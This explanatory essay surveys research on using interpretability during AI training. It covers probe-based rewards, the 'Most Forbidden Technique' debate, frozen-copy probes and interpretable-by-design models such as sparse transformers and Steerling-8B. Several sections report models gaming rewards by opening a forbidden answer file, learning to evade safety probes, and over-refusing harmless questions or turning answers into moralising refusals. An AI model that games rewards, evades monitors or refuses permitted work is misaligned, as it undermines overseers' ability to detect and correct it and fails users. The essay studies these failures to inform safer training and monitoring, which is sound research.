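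Wang and Murfet tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, which helps a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. When they gave the relevant tokens no weight, the circuit almost never formed. With normal weight, models usually had one attention head that completes the pattern. With four times the weight, models often had three.

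In a second experiment, small models had to judge whether brackets were correctly nested. A simpler rule, which only checked for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, also gave perfect scores in training, but it wrongly accepted sequences such as "))((". Models trained on the original data rejected these sequences 31% of the time on average. Adding examples chosen to favour counting reduced this to 0.4%, and adding examples chosen to favour nesting raised it to 49.7%.

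The second change worked, but not in the way Wang and Murfet intended. They had chosen the examples to make the counting solution more complex, as measured by how tightly it constrains the parameters, because their theory predicts that training favours simpler solutions. The examples instead made both solutions simpler, especially nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the equation, which describes very small changes in the data, may be unreliable for changes as large as theirs.

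Patterning fits the principle of not working against gradient descent, because the model trains normally on the reweighted data. But it requires a lot of advance knowledge. In the bracket experiment, the researchers already knew both rules, and they measured 30 trained models to find examples that distinguished one rule from the other. They have so far changed the data only once, before training, and leave adjustments during training to future work.

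### Labels that go out of date

A feature's label describes the model as it was when the SAE was trained, but the model keeps changing. If the pirate direction starts at (0, 1) and turns 60 degrees during training, to (0.87, 0.5), a reading along the old direction detects only half of the accent. Pure pirate speech also gives a reading of 0.87 along the arithmetic direction, so an algorithm that keeps changes labelled "arithmetic" would keep much of the accent.

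Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering models towards refusal on the accepted responses during DPO. After training, the original refusal vector had less effect on the model. Recomputing the vector from the trained model helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to make training less likely to counteract the vector, preserved its effect better.

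Developers could retrain the SAE and relabel its features during training, but this takes computation, and the old and new features may not match. Goodfire lists drift among the hardest problems it has to solve. It expects the early benefits to come after pretraining, when most of a model's internal structure has already formed. Drift should be slower at that stage, though Bhalla and colleagues' result comes from the same stage.

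### Lessons without a label

Even up-to-date labels cover only the features the SAE has found. The model also learns word frequencies, exact phrases and accidental links between subjects from its training text, and these may not correspond to any feature. If developers block only the changes they recognise as bad, they let the unlabelled ones through, but allowing only those they recognise as good may prevent the model from learning useful things that nobody has labelled.

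It is especially hard to keep a model from learning an ability it doesn't already have. In one of Riché and colleagues' experiments, the training answers were in French, written in a cipher that the model didn't yet know how to use. The researchers wanted it to learn the French without the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because a prompt can't bring out an ability that the model lacks, and the model might not have had a feature for the cipher yet either. The researchers' adapters worked because they could first train an adapter to use the cipher. But they knew about the cipher in advance, and a developer wouldn't have that knowledge if the model learned something unexpected.

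What a model learns from a training step can also be spread across several SAE features. On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath gave the example of the days of the week, which an SAE may split into seven features even though the model arranges them in a single circular pattern. A developer who wants to change how the model handles days in general gains little by adjusting the "Monday" feature and leaving the others until those days come up in the data.

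### What Goodfire has shown and what it hopes to do

Goodfire's plan to have a language model choose what should be learned from each example depends on algorithms that can keep some changes and drop others. The company says that such algorithms exist and that its current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. It eventually aims to specify complex computations and have training reliably produce them.

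The published evidence covers parts of this plan. Goodfire's essay shows how to list the lessons in a gradient, but it doesn't give an algorithm for choosing among them or measure how well such an algorithm works. Grant and colleagues tested a fixed vector that they chose before training. In Bhalla and colleagues' method, people choose before training, not at each step, which concepts to suppress. Goodfire's published work on reducing hallucinations uses a different method, with rewards computed from a probe.

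On The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said Goodfire was withholding some techniques for commercial and safety reasons. He also said developers should not yet use intentional design on a frontier model, partly because it might make later inspections less reliable. Penalising a model for what a detector finds risks teaching the model to evade the detector. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether choosing among parts of a gradient avoids this danger, but doesn't reach an answer. Outsiders can't test the selection algorithms until Goodfire publishes them.

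## Rewarding a model on the basis of what its internals show

Developers can also leave the training step as it is and change the objective, by adding a measurement of the model's internals to the loss or the reward. Olah called this feedback on process. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which he co-wrote, had suggested it as a way to train models to make the right decisions for the right reasons. The paper also warned that training a model to look right when examined with an interpretability tool might teach it to fool the tool's users.

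Outputs don't always reveal the reasons. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to spot the treatment instead of the disease. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a Goodfire paper, trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did. They tested it on four groups of patients, one for each combination of lung and drain. In the group where it did worst, it was right only 33.3% of the time. They then added a penalty:

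loss = task loss + λ × (how much the output depends on the drain's direction in the activations)²

This brought the worst group close to the 56.0% achieved by training on balanced data, and some versions did better. Each test group had only 25 patients, so the extra gain may be due to chance.

The classifier can still represent the drain, as long as its answer doesn't depend on it. Other penalties apply whenever a concept appears in the model's text or activations. A penalty on every activation related to harm could make it harder for a model to recognise harmful requests, which it must do in order to refuse them.

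### The Most Forbidden Technique

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train on what interpretability tools show. They may train on a model's final output, but not on the method that produced it or on the tool that reveals the method, because they need the tool to find out when the model is misbehaving. The argument has four premises:

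1. Training favours whatever improves the score.
2. If the score includes a tool's reading, a model can improve it either by changing its behaviour or by changing how it represents that behaviour.
3. Changing the representation may be easier.
4. If training changes only the representation, the tool stops giving information about the behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the same point more briefly in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes both writers in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

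Suppose a probe scores answers for hallucination from 0 to 1, and developers subtract the score from the reward. The model invents a date half the time, which scores 0.9, and otherwise says it doesn't know, which scores 0.1, so the average penalty is 0.5. If training reduces the invented dates to one answer in ten, the penalty falls to 0.18. If training instead changes the activations so that an invented date also scores 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.1 even though the model invents as many dates as before.

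Some experiments support the third premise. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that penalising a model with a probe can teach it to evade the probe, even if the probe was highly accurate before training. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, found that training directly against a fixed probe soon produced the desired probe scores but left much of the unwanted behaviour in place.

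### Why Goodfire runs the probe on a frozen copy

Fel and colleagues separate the two routes mathematically by writing the gradient of the average penalty as the sum of two terms. The first changes which answers the model writes, and the second changes the score a given answer receives. Developers can drop the second term by treating the score as a fixed number when they compute the gradient, as reinforcement learning normally does with a reward. But the model's activations still change between steps. If an invented date happens to score lower after some step, it earns more reward, and training reinforces it.

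In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's paper on reducing hallucinations, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also closed this route by keeping a copy of the model with its parameters fixed at their starting values. The model in training writes an answer, the copy processes the words, and the probe reads the copy's activations. An invented date then scores 0.9 regardless of how the model in training represents it, so that model can lower the penalty only by writing something else.

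This makes the method safer but also limits what it can detect. The probe measures how the frozen copy of the original model represents the text, so it misses anything the trained model comes to represent that doesn't show in its text. A reward model in ordinary preference training has much the same form, since it is usually a language model with a small trained readout that scores another model's text. So Goodfire's method trains on internals in a weaker sense than Mowshowitz had in mind.

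### The hallucination experiment

Rewarding a model for being accurate is expensive because somebody has to check each claim. Prasad and colleagues wanted to use probes for most of the checking. They worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the individual claims in Gemma's answers and checked them by web search.

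The researchers trained one probe on these labels to locate claims in the text and another to estimate whether each claim was false. On held-out examples, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of ranking a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen one that was not false. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

When the second probe flags a claim, the system opens a separate conversation and asks the model to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. Two more probes grade the response, one for retractions and the other for corrections. These are the reward probes, and during training they run on the frozen copy. The reward is a product:

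reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma scores the response's text for legibility and relevance. The reward multiplies these scores by the probe's score, so gibberish that scored 0.9 on the probe would get no reward if its legibility were zero. Good retractions are easier to learn than good corrections, so the researchers also pushed the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions.

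Training ran for 360 steps. Computing the rewards for the first 300 cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

### What the 58% consists of

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on 999 held-out questions, but most of the reduction came from inserting corrections and retractions while the model was still writing its answer. If the original Gemma made 100 false claims, training alone would prevent about 10. The insertions would prevent another 35, because later sentences would no longer build on earlier mistakes, and would directly correct or retract 13 more, leaving 42. The system also generates 32 versions of each intervention and uses the reward probes to choose among them.

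Without reward training, the original Gemma already achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same detection probes and inserted corrections. Goodfire acknowledges in its summary of the work, also called *Features as Rewards*, that some of the benefit comes from putting corrections into the text.

The model made fewer errors without saying less. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, and in a blind comparison Gemini chose them 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

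### Whether the probes still worked

To test the reward probes after training, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 interventions, based first on the frozen copy's activations and then on the trained model's own. The rates of successful correction and retraction were essentially the same both times. Goodfire concludes that training changed the model's behaviour far more easily than its representations.

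The detection probes also worked on the trained model. When the model inserted corrections into its answers, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all the false claims. But training never rewarded the model for its scores on these probes, so the results are only weak evidence about how well a probe works after a model has been rewarded for its scores on it.

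The test of the reward probes used a single training run. It measured only whether the probes still picked good interventions, and a probe can rank answers correctly even if its scores have all drifted upwards. More importantly, because of the frozen copy, training did not directly push the model to change how it represented its mistakes. The result shows that one setup avoided the problem, but not what would happen if training acted on the model's own activations.

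Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers. If it misjudged a style of correction, that style could therefore count as an improvement both to the probes and in the final grades, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The reward also didn't favour hallucination, so the model lost no reward by admitting doubt. A task that rewards cheating more than honest work would be a harder test. Prasad and colleagues accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training.

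### Later tests of when probes survive

The closest thing to a replication comes from Goodfire itself, where Fel and colleagues tried a task in which cheating increases the reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine numbers to reach a target, but the prompt gave only a range containing the target and forbade the model to open a file with the exact value. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. When the researchers subtracted a probe's score for forbidden actions from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file, and its rate of honest solutions rose to 96–98%.

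They compared three ways of computing the score. When the gradient passed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy on the trained model fell from 98% to 57% (guessing gives 50%). When the gradient didn't pass through the probe, accuracy was between 87% and 90%, whether the probe read the current model or a separate frozen one. In every case, a new linear probe fitted to the trained model reached 97% or 98%.

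Fel and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmful requests when they compared their rewards with Libon and colleagues' method of training through the probe. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. "New safe questions" are harmless questions that the researchers didn't use when choosing which version of the model to report.

| Training signal | Harmfulness, 0 to 1 | New safe questions answered | AUROC of the original probe |
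|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Gradient through a probe on the current model | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the current model, no gradient | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy, no gradient | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

In these experiments, blocking the gradient preserved the original probe, and the frozen copy added little further protection. But Wong and colleagues saw evasion from ordinary reward penalties too, which is a reason not to rely on blocking the gradient. The rewards also made the model refuse many harmless questions. With much longer training against the frozen copy, answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored as harmless but were useless. The frozen copy prevents one kind of evasion, but the model can still write text that exploits the probe's weaknesses.

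Libon and colleagues, who work mainly at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, give independent evidence. They let the gradient pass through the probes but updated the probes after every change to the model. This made models less harmful and more honest, and a freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as before. But the models could behave oddly, as when one responded to a question about how to make a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

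Both groups' evidence that a concept stays readable comes from labelled text. For example, Fel and colleagues passed answers written by other models, or by the original model, through the trained model and checked whether a probe could sort them. This shows that the trained model still represents the concept, but not that a probe would catch new, subtler misbehaviour in the model's own answers.

An accurate probe can also make a bad reward, even if nobody needs it as a monitor. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a probe that identified correct arithmetic almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters. When they added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

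### The dispute of February 2026

When Goodfire published its essay on intentional design, critics on LessWrong objected that the company was building the technique Mowshowitz had warned against. Neel Nanda defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, and some of the critics replied there. One argued that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper evidence to check. The same critic expected laboratories to adopt any useful technique unless somebody proved that it hid misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

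Nanda answered that all training optimises some proxy for what people want, and he saw no basic reason to accept training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He also argued that evading a probe only has to be harder than learning the desired behaviour, because gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. Goodfire's result fits this argument, since admitting doubt was an easy alternative to inventing facts.

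*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, adds a probabilistic argument that honesty should spread much faster than evasion during training. Suppose a model cheats on about half of 32 attempts, and an accurate probe flags 16. Of the 16 it passes, perhaps one is a missed cheat, so training reinforces 15 honest attempts and one evasive one. This is plausible for the first steps, but once the model rarely cheats in ways the probe can detect, most of the remaining cheating is the kind it misses. Wong and colleagues' finding that accuracy before training was a poor guide to success also counts against the argument.

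Nanda was more worried about refitting probes during training, because repeated refitting might produce a model that no probe can read. Libon and colleagues' results are evidence against this, at least in fairly short training runs on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Nanda also thought laboratories were unlikely to adopt any of these methods soon, because changing their training systems would be painful. A commenter replied that the work would take a few days at most.

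Byrnes thought the objection was completely right about straightforward training of language models, unless interpretability became good enough to detect every bad thought. But he argued that the human brain contains a safer version. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so something in the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. According to Byrnes, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently, so the reward changes what a person wants without directly changing the beliefs that produced it.

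A few days later he corrected himself. If a system came up with a deceptive plan by chance and the detector missed it, the reward would still teach the system to repeat it. The separation removes only the direct pressure to invent such plans. Language models also have no known division between beliefs and desires, so his defence doesn't currently apply to them.

### Interpretability as an independent test

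In machine learning, a test set is data that developers keep out of training so that the results on it are unbiased. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed using interpretability like a test set in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers would align a model by other means and then use interpretability to check whether they succeeded. The check would no longer be independent if they also trained the model on what the tools show.

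A commenter under the March post worked out when giving up the test would be worth it. Let c be the share of trained models that are misaligned and that the test would catch, and u the share that are misaligned and would pass. If developers discard every model that fails and train another until one passes, then

chance that the released model is misaligned = u / (1 − c)

Suppose 60 models in 100 are sound, 30 have faults the test would catch and 10 have faults it would miss. If developers retrain whenever a model fails the test, 10 of every 70 models that pass will be faulty, or about 14.3%. If they train on the tool instead, they can no longer rely on it to detect faults. To do better than 14.3%, the training would have to repair at least 26 of the 30 catchable models, since turning five of them into undetectable ones would bring the total to 15 in 100. The post's author objected that a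 single model may behave well at some times and badly at others. The calculation also leaves out the considerable cost of retraining a large model. But it does show why a test that misses a quarter of faulty models can still be worth keeping.

Nanda questioned whether current tests were good enough to be worth protecting. He didn't trust any existing lie detector, and he regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published model assessments as experimental. A test also becomes less reliable if developers keep selecting models that pass it. Another commenter suggested monitoring a probe's score during training without using it as a reward. If the score rose, developers would stop, find the tasks that taught the model to cheat, fix them and resume from an earlier version. Training would then not directly reward the model for evading the probe, although any fault the probe missed would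 still go unnoticed.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes leaving training on interpretability tools until the last stage and running the safety evaluations on the model from before it. Developers would trust the final model no more than the earlier one, and would do no further capability training on it. This keeps the training from distorting what the tools show about the earlier model, but the evaluations can't detect a fault that the last stage introduces.

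### Training with some tools and testing with others

Goodfire instead proposes using some tools in training and reserving others for a test before release. Tools used in training have to use little compute, but the test happens once, so it can be slow and thorough. The company suggests SAEs and similar methods for training, and more flexible tools for the test, such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It says developers would need to test any such arrangement extensively before using it on a frontier model.

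Using separate tools for training and testing helps only if the test tools can succeed where the training tools have failed. Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote to its essay that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a representation that breaks that assumption could make them all fail. Goodfire is more optimistic about testing with activation oracles because they are highly expressive, whereas simpler tools may miss some of the ways a model can represent a computation.

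Suppose a concept is present when two activations have the same sign, as in (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and absent when the signs differ, as in (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe can separate them, even after refitting. Multiplying the two activations does separate them, giving 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

Fel and colleagues found a code of this kind in a vision model they had trained while deleting the direction for an image's background. A nonlinear probe still recovered the background with an AUROC of 0.842. In their experiments on harmful requests, however, nonlinear probes improved on refitted linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the concept had mostly stayed in a form that linear probes could read. In both cases they knew which concept to look for and had labelled examples of it, which developers do not have for a fault that nobody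 has noticed.

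## Models built to be interpretable from the start

A model is interpretable by construction if its architecture or training objective forces part of its computation into a form that people can read. Developers choose this form before training, whereas probes and SAEs are used on models that could represent concepts in any way that lowered the loss. This leaves researchers with less to decipher, but the restriction may make the model less capable, and the unrestricted parts can stay as opaque as before.

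### Concept bottlenecks and softmax linear units

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first estimate concepts that people have labelled, then compute an answer from those estimates alone. A classifier for collapsed lungs might estimate whether an X-ray shows air around the lung and whether it shows a chest drain, then add the two estimates using learned weights. A doctor could see that the answer depended heavily on the drain and set its weight to zero.

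The approach has two weaknesses. A fixed list of concepts rarely covers everything a model needs, so Ismail and colleagues added a channel for unlabelled concepts when they extended the method to generative models in 2024. The second weakness is leakage, in which training packs extra information into a concept's estimate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender, which makes the label incomplete even though the arithmetic is still correct.

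Anthropic designed softmax linear units in 2022 to make individual neurons easier to interpret. The units multiply each neuron's value by its softmax weight, so large values suppress small ones. For example, values of 4, 1 and 1 become about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. This encourages the network to represent a concept with one strongly active neuron instead of weak activity across many. More neurons did match recognisable concepts, but as with leakage, some information seemed to move elsewhere. Anthropic found signs that other features were encoded in the small values, which a later normalisation step could enlarge again.

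### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while restricting the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over about the first half of training. In the sparsest models, roughly one parameter in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

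To see whether this produced simpler circuits, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still worked when they froze the rest of the network at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

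The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose it closes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model is right both times. In a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, and the model wrongly closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error, and they did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is a small example of Olah's claim that people who know why a system works will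 know more about when it will fail.

The researchers chose three circuits to study closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day. Even so, the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would be hard to trace for someone who didn't already know its task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense matrices. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero parameters shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss, but the team struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

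They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary, dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and passed the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on Python's use of colons, had a weaker effect. The dense model in both tests had only four layers, but the team suggests bridges could one day help people study a narrow subject, such as deception, in a large model.

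Sparse models also seem readable at a finer level than circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of sparse models' nonzero parameters could be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

### Steerling's concept library

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, returned to the concept bottleneck on a much larger scale with a language model of eight billion parameters, announced in *Steerling-8B* (2026). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Steerling is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right. The company has also tested its method on ordinary next-token models.

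A bottleneck needs labelled concepts, and no existing list was broad enough. Madsen and colleagues had a language model, Mistral Small, write tags for 44 million passages of text. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus of more than a trillion tokens.

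People checked a sample of the names. When they were shown only the words most associated with a concept, they found a recognisable idea 55% of the time and noise 17% of the time. On 34 concepts, raters gave Mistral's names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The names are usually reasonable, though the sample was a tiny part of the library.

The library mostly covers the subjects people write about. Science accounts for 38% of it, and only eight labels were chosen for their relevance to alignment, so a developer looking for an unexpected kind of dishonesty may find no label for it.

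### How the output score breaks down

The concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores possible tokens. It splits the final activations, h, into three parts:

h = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Each concept has a learned direction, and the module estimates how strongly the concept is present, from 0 to 1. The known concepts come from the library. The roughly 101,000 discovered concepts have no labels in advance, and the model learns what they represent. The residual is whatever the known and discovered concepts don't capture.

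The model scores a token by multiplying each entry of h by the token's matching weight and adding the results, so the score is the sum of the scores of the parts. If the activations are (1.6, 2.5) and the weights for "matey" are (−0.5, 2), the score for "matey" is 1.6 × (−0.5) + 2.5 × 2 = 4.2.

| Part of the activations | Strength × direction | Contribution to the score for "matey" |
|---|---|---|
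| Pirate speech (known) | 0.9 × (0, 2) = (0, 1.8) | 3.6 |
| Arithmetic (known) | 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 0) | −0.5 |
| A discovered concept | 0.4 × (1, 1) = (0.4, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| Total | (1.6, 2.5) | 4.2 |

This breakdown is exact for any choice of concepts, because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the concepts. Its exactness is therefore not evidence that the concepts are labelled correctly. If someone had mislabelled the pirate direction as French, the total would still be 4.2.

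Training gives the concepts their meaning. It adds three terms to the usual language-modelling loss. The first rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, the second pushes the discovered concepts to account for what the labelled ones miss, and the third penalises overlap between the two groups. Training also randomly drops parts of the residual so that the model doesn't rely on it too heavily. To limit leakage, the developers often replaced the model's estimates with the true labels during pretraining, as Koh and colleagues had done.

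### Scaling laws for readability

In August 2026 the company published Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), which describes how four measures change with the size of the model and the amount of training data:

- **Concept loss:** how badly the module detects the labelled concepts.
- **Independence loss:** how much the known and discovered concepts overlap.
- **Concept contribution:** the share of the output score that comes from concepts, known or discovered, and not from the residual.
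- **Known concept alignment:** how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its name, as rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

The researchers fitted the same formula to each measure, m:

m = e ± (A × P^−α + B × D^−β)

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that the measure approaches at unlimited scale. The sign is plus for the two losses, which should fall, and minus for the other two measures, which should rise. The exponents α and β set how quickly the measure improves with more parameters and more data. If α is 0.9, as it was for independence loss in the diffusion models, doubling the number of parameters cuts the first term by almost half.

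A simpler formula based only on total computation explained 49% to 75% of the variation (measured by R²), compared with 62% to 94% for the joint formula. The joint formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three, so it was bound to fit somewhat better, but the pattern it found is still informative. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and at keeping the known and discovered ones apart, while more data mainly helped the concepts match their human labels. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose whether to favour model size or data.

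In a harder test, Madsen and colleagues fitted the formulas to smaller models and checked their predictions against Steerling, which used about 250 times as much computation as the largest of those models.

| Measure | Better if | Predicted from computation | Predicted by joint formula | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
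| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs reports that independence loss was better than predicted, but this is true only of the simpler formula. The loss was two and a half times what the joint formula predicted, and the company recommends the joint formula for planning. The loss also changed a great deal for reasons other than scale: it rose sharply late in pretraining, fell after the developers changed the training recipe, and rose to 2.86 when they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

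The other predictions were closer, but the measures are weaker than they look. Concept loss is tiny for almost any model because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. The annotator assigns about eight per passage, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would score about 0.0022. Concept contribution counts discovered concepts in full, although they have no human label. In the "matey" example, the contribution score would be 0.88, about the same as Steerling's, and it would not change if the known and discovered concepts swapped contributions. The alignment ratings come from Mistral Small, which also named the concepts, so they may partly reflect Mistral's associations.

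### What happens beneath the concept module

All four measures describe the module that Guide Labs added. The 32 layers beneath it are an ordinary transformer, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. If Steerling answers "56" to "7 times 8", the module might show that arithmetic contributed to the score, but not whether the model multiplied the numbers or recalled a memorised table. The sparse transformers expose that kind of mechanism, but only in very small models.

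Guide Labs' claim that larger models become easier to understand applies to models trained with its module, and to the module's concepts. It may not hold for ordinary models.

A LessWrong post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model's internals to match labels resembles the Most Forbidden Technique, and could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its decisions. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) similarly notes that in Steerling, only the training objective enforces isolation and consistency, two of the properties the paper requires of an interpretable model.

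Steering, which adds a concept's direction to the model's layers, is one way to check. After pretraining, steering often made the text worse, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to steering, and its combined score for expressing the concept and writing fluently rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. The pretrained model had already scored 1.16 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead.

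An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), changed Steerling's concept activations directly and tried other methods on an ordinary Qwen model. It concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors. However, it describes Steerling's library as medical, when only 8% of the concepts are about medicine, so it may not have been a fair test of the library.

### The cost in performance

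According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling comes within about 10% of the average score of six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It averaged 51.6 over seven benchmarks. The two models from 2023, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, averaged 48.2 and 49.3, and the four newer ones averaged between 60.0 and 67.3.

Steerling's lead over the two older models comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 44.4, while the older models scored 13.1 and 17.4. Its developers had added mathematics to the later training data because the model was weak at it. Without GSM8K, Steerling averaged 52.9, slightly below Llama 2's 54.0 and DeepSeek's 54.6. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6 on another set of benchmarks, above Llama 2's 27.9 but below DeepSeek's 37.4.

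These comparisons don't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. The scaling experiments are better for this because they include models trained on the same data with and without the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude from them that readability reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. But the largest budget they gave the ordinary models was about 760 times smaller than Steerling's. The module also makes up as much as 89% of the parameters in the smallest concept models, compared with about 4% of Steerling's. This handicaps the smallest models and makes concept models appear to improve faster with scale than they really do. A direct test would require training an eight-billion-parameter model on Steerling's data without the module.

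There is clearer evidence that requiring a model to explain everything can reduce its accuracy. The researchers kept the residual after testing a smaller model without it, in which every prediction had to come from known or discovered concepts. Concept contribution rose to 1.0, the maximum, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short text, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%.

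## Whether concepts inside larger models are easier or harder to understand

Models with a concept module become easier to interpret as they grow, by Madsen and colleagues' own measures. Most models have no such module, and researchers disagree about how size affects them. Deliberate design should get easier with scale if larger models hold clearer concepts, but if the concepts blur or become unfamiliar, the tools will have to improve just to keep up.

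### Olah's curve

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger described Olah's graph of model interpretability against model strength. Interpretability starts high, drops, rises to a peak at around human-level performance, and then falls again. Each of these four claims could be wrong even if the others are right.

| Strength of the model | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | People can read the model directly, as they read the coefficients of a linear regression | Simple models that nobody can follow |
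| Intermediate | The model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs, so it relies on confused ones | Small networks with clean concepts |
| Strong, up to about human level | Concepts become clearer as models improve | Better models whose concepts are no clearer |
| Beyond human level | Concepts stay precise but become alien to people | Superhuman models that use only familiar concepts, or vague ones |

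A model in the valley might lack the capacity for a feature specific to pirate speech. It could instead rely on a mix of cues, such as apostrophes and mentions of the sea, so it would also respond to a fishing report.

Olah's evidence came from image classifiers. He described it in a comment on a later LessWrong post, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, where he also warned readers not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to express a vague intuition. A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard with one. Large convolutional networks trained on small images are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner that Zeiler and Fergus examined, has quite a few interpretable neurons, and InceptionV1, from 2014, seemed to him noticeably clearer still.

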